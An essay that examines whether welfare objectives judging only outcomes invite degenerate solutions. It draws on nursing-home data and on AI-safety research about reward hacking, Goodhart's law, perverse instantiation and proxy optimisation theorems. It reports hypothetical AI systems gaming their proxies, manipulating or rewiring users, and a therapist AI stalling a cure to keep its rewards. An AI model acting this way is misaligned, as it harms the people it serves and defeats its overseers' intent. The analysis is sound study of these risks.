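# Whether welfare objectives that judge only outcomes invite degenerate solutions

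## What an outcome-only objective is and how it can be met perversely

An objective is a rule for scoring results. An outcome-only objective scores the final state of affairs and gives no weight to how anyone reached it. Governments, health services and software companies often set objectives of this kind for human welfare, such as more years of good health, higher average happiness or more satisfied users. The worry is that someone can meet such an objective with a degenerate solution, which scores well but defeats the objective's purpose.

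If a care home's managers are told only to minimise the distress that residents report, the ordinary way to comply is to find out what troubles people and fix it. But staff can also corrupt the measure, by discouraging complaints or failing to record them. They can change the person, since a sedated resident reports very little. Or they can change who is counted, by moving the most distressed residents elsewhere or finding a rule that excludes them from the figures. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, raises the same problem for a device that steers brain activity, where a controller rewarded for lower reported distress might relieve the distress or might make its user less inclined to mention it.

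Corrupting the measure, changing the person and changing who is counted are the three routes against which the later sections test each objective.

### The three routes in American nursing homes

The US government publishes star ratings for nursing homes, and the homes supply much of the data on quality of care. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics*, checked those data for 13,179 homes by linking the homes' own assessments to hospital records from 2011 to 2017. Among cases that led to hospital admission, the homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 falls with major injury and 67.7% of serious pressure ulcers. Homes that reported fewer than half of their falls had an average quality rating of 3.69 out of five, slightly above the 3.52 average for homes that reported more than four in five, even though hospitals admitted residents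 from both groups for such falls at nearly the same rate. The linked records don't show why homes left cases out, and some of the gap may be carelessness, but an omission improves the score equally whether or not it is deliberate.

One perverse way to meet an outcome-only objective is to change the person, as HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) illustrates. In it, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed inspections of 40 homes. Antipsychotic drugs can sedate, and the US drug regulator warns that they may raise the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. At a home in Virginia, a woman with dementia became upset and made noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light. The home gave her an antipsychotic, citing the yelling. Another home gave the drugs to a 102-year-old whom it considered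 combative while staff changed her, although a nurse had found that explaining what was happening calmed her down. One director of nursing called medication "fastest and easiest". Nobody had ordered these homes to minimise reported distress, so the cases illustrate how such an objective could be met, not the effect of setting it.

One of the government's quality measures is the percentage of a nursing home's residents who receive antipsychotics, excluding anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes one home whose reported rate fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent within a few years, while staff systematically added the diagnosis to residents' records. At another home, a nurse practitioner added it to dozens of records in a day. It is less clear how common this was, because the inspector general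 deliberately selected the 40 homes and did not treat them as representative. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported on a study which found that the share of newly admitted long-stay residents with any of the diagnoses the measure excludes rose from about 2.2 percent between 2009 and 2018 but never passed 2.9 percent. Those figures suggest that most homes probably did not add diagnoses to change who was counted, although any home could have.

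Philosophers have considered an extreme version of this last route. Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer something before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart conceded that Popper also held principles against tyranny and in favour of tolerance, but thought that anyone who took the duty to reduce suffering seriously would let it override them. Smart also observed that "maximise happiness" handles the case better, because it counts the happiness people would lose by dying.

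### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Reported distress is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they really value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on training machines by reward, argues that designers pick a proxy because it seems to capture the true goal under some baseline pattern of behaviour, and defines a proxy by that correlation. In a home that gives ordinary care, a resident who complains less is probably more comfortable. That correlation may break down once staff try to reduce complaints without addressing their causes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the general principle, Goodhart's law, in its usual form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

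*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes part of this idea. If T is the score on the true goal and P is the score on the proxy, the pair is "hackable" when there are two ways of behaving, a and b, such that P(a) < P(b) but T(a) > T(b). Switching from a to b then raises the proxy score but lowers the true score.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's score covers only the attic and the bedroom, it may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its score can lower the owner's. If the score covers only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the robot's score from zero to one and lowers the owner's from two to one. The second proxy is therefore hackable, while the first is not, even though it also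 leaves out a room.

Saying that a proxy is hackable is a weaker claim than saying that it has a degenerate solution, because it means only that a bad trade exists among the available options. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that one cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting behaviour will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. For example, a nursing home may underreport its falls and still look after people well.

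The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI meets its goal as stated but in a way its makers did not intend. A related term, "wireheading", means producing the reward or pleasure signal directly instead of producing the things that normally cause it, as rats did when experimenters let them press a lever to stimulate their own brains.

### What counts, how it comes about and how hard anyone pursues it

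Complaints about welfare objectives often run together three separate matters, and the care home's instruction can go wrong on any of them.

Outcome-only objectives differ in what they count. They might count pleasure, health, the satisfaction of preferences, or capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something a person has reason to value. Health services often count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's state of health. Social media companies count engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. The choice affects which perverse ways of meeting the objective remain possible. If the care home's score could track actual distress instead of reports of it, hiding complaints would achieve nothing, but sedation and exclusion would still work. If the score also included enjoyment, sedation would lose points for the enjoyment it prevented.

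A process-based objective scores the steps taken or the methods used, alone or together with the result. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, already has such rules: homes may not use drugs to restrain residents for the convenience of staff, and they must normally try care without drugs first. Two homes with equally quiet residents can therefore receive different verdicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommendation system that has no such rules and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, either because the content changes their interests or because it drives some of them away. Krueger and colleagues would in many cases call the second method cheating, but the designers did not specify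 how the system should achieve accuracy.

They do not treat every such influence as bad. A collision alarm also changes the behaviour its predictions depend on, because drivers brake when they hear it, as intended. Therapy and education are likewise meant to change people. So changing the person is a degenerate solution only when the change defeats the purpose of the objective, and a ban on all influence would rule out much of what welfare policy is for.

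The risk of a perverse solution also depends on how hard anyone pursues the objective. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of methods that train AI systems on human judgements, reports that strongly optimising an imperfect proxy tends to produce poor performance on the underlying goal. Skalse and colleagues describe training runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The search method matters too. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues kept the performance measure fixed and added an outer layer of training that repeatedly copied the most successful learners. Users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further. A care home that glances at its complaint figures once a year may never find any of the three routes, whereas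 one whose income depends on those figures has a reason to look for them.

### Three theories of wellbeing

What a welfare objective should count depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually group theories of this into three families.

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern exponent, measured both by their duration and intensity. Hedonists use "pain" broadly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that it covers nausea, depression and itching, so residents' distress matters on this view. A standard objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is that if only duration and intensity matter, a long enough oyster life of faint pleasures must be better than eighty fulfilling human years. Some hedonists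 accept this conclusion.

On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their current dominance to economics, where choices are easier to observe than pleasure and pain are to measure. The theories can also explain why life goes well for someone who wants quiet contemplation more than pleasure, and gets it. But they have trouble with manufactured desires. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. Someone who starts taking it satisfies one more desire each day, but few people would say that this improves their life.

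Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. On this view, a sedated resident who has lost touch with friends is worse off, even if calm. Critics often call the theory elitist because someone has to draw up the list for everybody else. Its defenders can respond by putting autonomy on the list, or by adopting a hybrid theory in which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

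An outcome-only objective can be based on any of the three theories of welfare. Choosing a theory doesn't settle whether it matters how an outcome is reached, or how strongly to optimize for that outcome.

### Why welfare is an unusual target

Many targets have a reference point outside the thing being changed. A doctor who restores movement to an injured arm can compare the result with what the patient could do before. Welfare lies at least partly inside the person, and is often measured through what that person says or does. HHS OIG's report on antipsychotic drugs describes a resident with dementia who seemed a little more agitated than usual. His physician raised the dose of his antipsychotic. The man turned out to have pneumonia, and he returned from hospital treatment much improved, even singing. The drug had acted on his agitation, which was the best available sign that something was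 wrong.

When someone has been sedated, it is hard to tell corrupting the measure from changing the person. The difference depends on whether their condition has improved or only the report of it, and the only person who might know cannot answer.

Beyond the problem of lost information, an intervention can change the standards by which someone judges it. In Fekete's example, a person seeks relief from anxiety and afterwards no longer values the caution that anxiety used to supply. Giving the earlier self a veto would deny people transformations they deliberately seek. But if the later self decides, almost any intervention can look like a success, even one that leaves a person content but indifferent to everything they once cared about. Fekete argues that this contentment is part of the outcome being judged, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that the outcome is good.

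Recommendation systems raise a similar problem on a larger scale. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. The paper suggests comparing the shift with a "safe" baseline, such as how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. This gives an auditor a point of comparison outside the altered person, but it assumes that the changes that would have happened anyway were acceptable.

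There are three competing views of what, if anything, goes wrong in these cases. The first is that the fault lies in judging only by outcomes, and that no improvement in what the objective counts will fix it. The second is that the fault lies in the measure, and that an objective which counted the right things could safely ignore how the outcome was reached. The third, which some hedonists defend, is that certain results people call degenerate are not faults at all, because the objective has achieved its purpose if the pleasure is real and the suffering has gone.

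## The case that judging only by outcomes is the fault

Critics of outcome-only objectives argue that they do not penalise wrongful ways of reaching an outcome. Suppose an inspector scores a care home only on how calm its residents are. The home gains no points for asking a resident before giving her a drug, telling her honestly what it does, or leaving her body alone. Each of these takes time, and if she refuses, the staff have to find another way to calm her. Overriding her is quicker and loses no points. A tired or unimaginative manager may never think of it, but a more capable optimiser, meaning any person or system that searches for ways to raise a score, will consider more options and choose the easiest. Greater skill therefore makes the problem worse. On this view, nobody can repair the objective by improving what it counts, because the mistake was to leave the choice of means open.

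Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made a similar point in 1984. He compared machines to servants and warned that the more methods we leave open to them, the more we expose ourselves to accidents (quoted in Muehlhauser and Helm, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, 2012).

### Patching the instruction

The best-known examples of perverse instantiation concern happiness. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a very capable AI to promote happiness and might give it the goal of making people smile. As the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) summarises the example, the programmer probably has jokes in mind, but the AI could get the same result with less effort by paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile. Smiles are a good sign of happiness only when happiness causes them, and in this case paralysis would cause them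 instead.

The programmer then forbids the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles. The AI instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls them, since the ban rules out only one way of producing smiles. So the programmer asks for the real aim, happiness, instead of smiles, which are only a sign of it. The AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and never switches them off.

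This last patch fails because the programmer meant happiness that comes from a life going well, and the goal does not include that condition. Bostrom argues that the AI would keep the same goal even if it understood what the programmer meant. The condition is also hard to add. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition must ultimately be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

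One patch restricts the means by forbidding contact with the face, and the other improves the measure by asking for happiness instead of smiles. Both fail, so the sequence gives no more reason to blame the neglect of means than the choice of measure. The amended smile goal is a small process-based objective, since it rules out a method, and the AI gets around it in one step. Critics of outcome-only objectives can reply that listing forbidden methods one at a time is a poor way to control means, and that an AI should use only methods that the people affected have agreed to.

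A few failed patches also don't show that every patch must fail. Bostrom says his examples are a tiny sample and that some perverse solutions may be beyond human imagination, which is possible but hard to test. A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group on the book, suggested a broader patch, which was to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The participant argued that an AI that could not understand the second half of that instruction could not be relied on to understand "make ten paperclips" either. The argument has some force for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, but less for one that maximises a numerical score, because someone still has to turn "as usual" into a number.

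### Many values and small errors

Muehlhauser and Helm apply a similar test to whole moral theories. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie is enormously powerful and follows its principles literally, and they expect both to be true of a sufficiently capable machine.

If such a machine had to maximise human pleasure, it could change people by restructuring their brains so that lying still on the ground was as pleasant as possible. If "pleasure" covered any reward signal, including artificial ones, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each driving its own signal as high as it could, which would both corrupt the measure and change who is counted. A machine meant to satisfy desires could probably do so more easily by rewriting them. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying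 one person's can frustrate another's, but the machine could avoid both problems by making everyone want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm do not conclude that the focus on outcomes is to blame. They expect a machine built on Kantian duties to fail the test as well, and they doubt that adding rules would work. A machine could delete a rule that sat outside its goals, or build a second machine without it. A rule inside its goals, such as a ban on harming humans, would need definitions of "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain would raise the same problem as a goal based on pleasure. They recommend a goal based on what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have, which is still a goal about outcomes.

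Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues that goals like these go wrong because human value has many parts, and losing one of them can destroy almost all of the value. In a passage that IEET quotes, he compares a goal that is 90 percent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which doesn't reach someone 90 percent similar to the right person. He imagines an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. It might devote most of its computing power to replaying one ideal experience with trivial variations. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value.

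The phone number analogy illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, but a stew missing one ingredient is usually still worth eating. Which comparison fits depends on what an optimiser does to the part of value its goal omits. If it leaves that part alone, the loss may be small.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this observation into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

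In the model, L attributes describe the state of the world. People want more of each, and their true utility depends on all L. A robot receives a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L, because its designers cannot list everything they care about. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot changes the world in small steps to raise the proxy.

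Theorem 1 states that if this process converges on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose the robot has stopped while an unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. It could reduce that attribute slightly, which would free some resources without lowering the proxy, and use them to increase an attribute that the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy, so the process had not converged.

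In a small example of how this can go wrong, the true utility of a care home's residents is ln a + ln b + ln c, where a is their comfort, b is the quality of their sleep and c is their control over their own treatment. The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before and make utility fall steeply as any attribute nears zero. The three attributes share a budget of 12 units, and none can fall below 0.01. The proxy is ln a + ln b, which weights comfort and sleep equally and omits control.

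| Stage | a | b | c | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 3 units unspent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Unspent units go to comfort and sleep | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.01 | 4.11 |
| Control falls to 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Control reaches its floor | 5.995 | 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first both scores rise, because the optimiser is using idle resources. After that, it can increase comfort and sleep only by reducing control. The final stage raises the proxy by only 0.17 and lowers true utility by 4.43. This illustrates the critics' argument that if an objective leaves out consent, honesty or bodily integrity, and these compete for resources with what it includes, a thorough optimiser will sacrifice them.

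Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these the proxy includes.

Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad. If true utility in the care home were simply a + b + c, the optimiser would still drive control to its floor, but utility would rise from 9 to 12, the highest total the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, which guarantees harm under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. For any level of utility, however low, there is then a floor low enough to let the optimiser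 push utility below that level.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that a high floor can prevent the loss. If control could not fall below 1, the care home would end up at 3.41, slightly better than where it began. Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can surely do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

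Neth suggests a condition that is easier to check: some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor now, and every possible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The care home meets the condition when the floor is 0.01 and fails it when the floor is 1. The result concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the harm arrives.

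### Harm from an objective that mentions everything

Adding the missing attributes to an objective may not be enough to repair it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people care about and differ from true utility only in how they trade one attribute against another.

Their result applies when the set of possible states is bounded, and it concerns the Pareto frontier, the states where increasing any attribute means reducing another. There is a proxy of this kind that brings people's expected value down to η or below as optimisation grows stronger, whatever method the optimiser uses, if and only if people value some frontier state at η or less. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction.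 Serving the most meals, with no regard for satisfaction, is a frontier state, so some proxy that rewards both will still lead there.

The care home can fail in the same way. Take the proxy 2a + b + c, which counts all three attributes and gives comfort double weight. Each unit of the budget scores more when it goes to comfort, so the optimiser puts everything there and leaves sleep and control at 0.01. True utility falls to about −6.73, far below the −1.02 that resulted from leaving out control altogether. This happens because the proxy gives sleep a fixed weight, even though sleep becomes more valuable as it runs out.

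Another model in the paper is relevant to Yudkowsky's claim about goals that are 90 percent right. In this model, the AI may disagree with people about a limited share of possible states. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, and one of the four settings makes two trains collide. If the AI values the other three settings exactly as people do but ranks the collision highest, it will cause the collision. In a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, an error about a single state can be enough to cause the worst outcome.

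These theorems establish that harmful proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability would require further assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A complete list of values therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but the paper doesn't estimate how often it would fail.

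### Harm from rewarding a step towards the goal

If judging only the result is dangerous, a designer might reward good steps along the way. AI systems sometimes end up rewarding steps by accident, because they often learn what to pursue from people's choices. A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A system that can't tell which is true may treat eating vegetables as a goal in itself.

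*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this confusion can do. An agent begins in a common state that gives no reward. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

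With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly attaches a reward of 5 to the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Under the mistaken reward, staying there earns 5 per step and completing the cycle earns about 1.03, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

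The general result covers proxies that blend a state's true reward with its value as a route to later rewards. A large enough M and a small enough ε will produce the worst outcome, however small the weight on that second part. Marklund and colleagues trace this to two features of the example. The agent can't visit the rewarding state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a useful state that gives little reward.

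They imagine how the same thing might happen with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for gradually longer periods. An AI rewarded for each short abstention would have an incentive never to lengthen them, because a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop. The therapist is hypothetical and the theorem covers only the three-state example, though game-playing agents have got stuck in a similar way.

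This result is awkward for critics of outcome-only objectives, because rewarding steps is one way to make an objective depend on the path, and here it causes the failure. An agent scored only on the true reward would have gone on to the goal. The critics' position is easier to defend if they want to limit the means an agent may use rather than reward it for using approved ones.

### Whether the theorem counts against judging outcomes

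In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people's utility depends only on the state of the world, not on how the robot brought it about. If the care home's optimiser had this true utility function instead of the proxy, it would settle on 4 units of each attribute and a utility of 4.16, the best result available. The true utility function therefore judges only outcomes and produces no degenerate solution. The harm comes from omitting attributes from the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard better optimisation as clearly justified when the objective is complete.

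One of their remedies also works without judging methods, because it restricts only the state of the world. They consider a robot that must keep every unmentioned attribute at its original level. In the care home, this would hold control at 3 and stop the optimiser at a utility of 4.11, close to the maximum. They acknowledge that the restriction would be hard to put into practice, because the designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they cannot list.

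Critics can answer that some of what matters is not part of the final state. Suppose two residents end up equally healthy, calm and independent after taking the same drug. One agreed to take it, while staff hid it in the other's food and she never found out. If the second case is worse, an outcome-only objective cannot reflect the difference, however many attributes it lists.

Neth notes that a true utility function can incorporate concerns such as fairness and justice. It could presumably incorporate honesty too, by counting the deception as part of the outcome. But an objective that deducts points because staff deceived someone is no longer outcome-only, since it gives weight to how the result came about. The critics' case then rests on the moral premise that the deception was wrong apart from its effects, which the theorem neither supports nor undermines. Someone who thinks deception is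 bad only because it eventually damages trust or independence can look for a measure that detects that damage.

Objectives that restrict means can also have omissions. For example, a rule against touching the face doesn't protect the brain. Medicare's rules did not stop some nursing homes from drugging residents to keep them quiet, so a restriction also has to be enforceable.

A more practical argument for restricting means does not depend on the moral premise. Unlike a list of banned methods, a consent requirement lets a resident refuse for reasons that no designer anticipated. For example, she may value being alert when her daughter visits, although nobody put that in the objective. In the model's terms, her refusal can keep an unmentioned attribute well above its floor without anyone naming or measuring it. But this protection depends on her ability to refuse. Someone with advanced dementia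 may not understand the question, and an optimiser that needs a resident's agreement has a reason to get it by pressure or deception unless the rules exclude those too.

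## The case that the measure is at fault, not the focus on outcomes

In each example so far, the optimiser maximises something that few people would accept as a full account of welfare, such as smiles, pleasure signals, or comfort and sleep without control. Defenders of outcome-based objectives conclude that the measure is at fault. Someone with a permanently active electrode in the brain has plenty of pleasure but no friends, projects or understanding of the world. An account of welfare that included those things would rank this result low, so it would give an optimiser no reason to produce it.

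Philosophers blamed the measure long before anyone worried about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* lists a duty to lobotomise people among the unwelcome implications of maximising pleasure as Bentham measured it. The duty would arise if lobotomies let people enjoy simple bodily pleasures free of intellectual discontent. John Stuart Mill responded that intellectual pleasures are of a higher kind, and that no quantity of bodily pleasure could be as good as enough of them. G. E. Moore went further and counted goods other than pleasure. Both could rank the outcome of the lobotomy low without adding a rule against the act itself.

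The view can easily become true by definition. If its defenders blame the measure after every bad result, they don't help anyone who has to write an objective. To be useful, they need to produce a better measure in advance or explain how an optimiser could find one.

### Richer measures of welfare

The most common survey measure of wellbeing is a question about how satisfied people are with their life as a whole. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and Public Choice*, report that people who say they are happy smile more in company, sleep better, are less likely to kill themselves, and are rated as happy by their friends and spouses. The question improves on a care home's distress score, because a drugged resident may report little distress and still be dissatisfied with her life.

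A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, turns such answers into a quantity officials can add up. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If better company raises a resident's satisfaction from 4 to 6 and she lives for three more years, the gain is six WELLBYs. In 2021 the UK Treasury published guidance that lets officials use WELLBYs when comparing the costs and benefits of public projects.

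Totals and averages create different incentives to change who is counted. Suppose nine residents rate their lives at 7 and a tenth rates hers at 2. The average is 6.5. If the tenth dies, or the survey leaves her out, the average rises to 7, but the yearly total falls from 65 WELLBYs to 63. Using the total therefore removes the incentive to lose unhappy people, but creates an incentive to add people.

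Neither version does much to stop an optimiser from changing the person. People adapt to many misfortunes. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, cite a study in which people's average life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability but had almost recovered two years later. A government that cared only about satisfaction would have less reason to prevent or compensate such injuries. It could also manipulate how people adapt, like the government Frey and Stutzer imagine in their earlier paper, which first lowers its citizens' material aspirations so that they appreciate later benefits more.

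An index with many items, such as health, friendships and freedom as well as satisfaction, would catch some of these cases. Low aspirations might raise the satisfaction score while the freedom score stayed flat. But someone has to choose how to weight the items, and Frey and Stutzer point out that this gives whoever builds the index a lot of room to influence the result. Even honestly chosen weights can do harm if they are wrong, as Cross and colleagues showed for proxies that include everything people value. These measures rule out some degenerate solutions that a distress score would allow, but none comes close to ranking every horrific outcome low.

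### Whether a capable machine could misread "happy"

Perhaps nobody needs to write the correct measure down, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would already know what people mean by happiness. Loosemore (2014) makes this argument most fully in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In the title's scenario, a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. The machine would have to be extraordinarily capable to do this against universal resistance, yet also believe that benevolence might involve forcing people into something they violently oppose. Loosemore writes that if a person seriously proposed such a plan, most of us would question that person's sanity.

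The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's example of a machine that learns to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard could not see how a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would fail to tell a picture from a person. Yudkowsky answered that the simplest rule that fits a million training pictures may still count tiny smileys as smiling faces. In his view, critics were picturing a ghost inside the machine that reads the machine's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes.

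Loosemore replies that ordinary checking code could do the ghost's job by comparing each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea of such code, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that must ask before it acts would have to ask before it rewired anyone. He is right if the machine may not act without approval, but if approval is only another score to raise, Yudkowsky's worry still applies. This part of Loosemore's defence therefore depends on a rule about means, which is what critics of outcome-only objectives wanted.

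Loosemore's main argument, which does not depend on such a rule, is that an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors and its searches are cut short for lack of resources. If its programmers protested that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would therefore have good evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. It could continue only by treating its conclusions as beyond doubt, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He considers this so incoherent that a machine built on it would probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

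The standard reply is that knowing what someone meant is different from caring about it. A machine that scores dopamine levels need not make any factual mistake. It can agree that its programmers wanted something else and wrote the goal badly, and the drip will still score highest. Knowing that it could be wrong gives it a reason to check whether the drip works, but no reason to adopt a different goal unless its goal already gives weight to what the programmers intended. People can behave the same way. The nursing home staff who added false diagnoses of schizophrenia presumably understood what the antipsychotic measure was for.

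Loosemore's argument is therefore stronger against a machine whose goal is the word "happiness", which it must interpret using everything it knows, than against one with a fixed numerical reward. He blames the scenarios on a particular design that calculates utility from explicit goal statements. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints jointly shape both beliefs and goals, so that no single bad definition can determine what the system does. As evidence that this works, he cited the roughly seven billion people then alive.

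Large language models have since made part of the dispute less hypothetical. They are neural networks, which resemble Loosemore's preferred design more than the logical one, and they usually interpret ordinary requests as the speaker intended. Some people argue that this should make everyone less worried, because the models act on the intended meaning as well as predicting it. Others answer that understanding was never supposed to be the hard part, and that designers cannot ask a finished machine how they should have trained it. A trained model may well contain a better account of human welfare than anyone could write down, which supports the view that a better measure is enough. But its designers still have to make the model pursue welfare as that account describes it.

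### Writing a rule about means as a ranking of outcomes

No list of attributes seemed able to distinguish the resident who agreed to take a drug from the equally healthy one whose carers hid it in her food. One answer is to define outcomes more broadly. Many philosophers now think an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself. The second resident's outcome then includes a deception, so a ranking of outcomes can place it below the first resident's.

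Rewriting a moral theory in this way is called consequentialising. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to build into the consequences whatever features of an action count as relevant under the theory. A rule against breaking promises becomes the claim that a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the rule has no exceptions, avoiding a broken promise takes priority over every other good. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialised.

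The recipe leaves open how much a violation should count. If deceiving a resident takes 5 points off the care home's score, staff who want the highest score will deceive her whenever they expect to gain 6 by it. If the penalty is infinite, no benefit can justify even a small risk of misleading someone, and staff may become afraid to speak to residents at all. Anyone who writes a rule about deception has to make the same decision about exceptions, so the rewriting doesn't avoid it.

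Another difficulty is that many rules apply to a person's own actions. Suppose a nurse can stop two colleagues from each secretly drugging a resident only by secretly drugging one herself. A ranking that only counts deceptions favours her doing it, since one is fewer than two. Most people who believe in a rule against deception would say that she still shouldn't. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, for example, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

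Brown objects that this abandons the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise. He defines consequentialism as the claim that exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds always picks out the right acts, then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
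- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one option that is not wrong.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

The nurse's rule fails the first condition. A theory of absolute rights fails the second if people sometimes cannot avoid violating one right or another. The third condition rules out some theories on which "good enough" is acceptable. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80 percent of the wellbeing of the best available. If the options provide 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is allowed and 80 is not. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, so both 100 and 80 are allowed. No single ranking can produce both results, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to tie.

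Some philosophers dispute these limits. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a theory with agent-neutral value can accommodate rules like the nurse's. The first limit also matters less to the designer of a single machine, who needs only one agent's ranking. But making the ranking relative to the agent may not be enough. A machine that minimises the number of lies it tells over its lifetime would lie once today to avoid lying twice tomorrow, so the ranking would also have to depend on the time of the choice.

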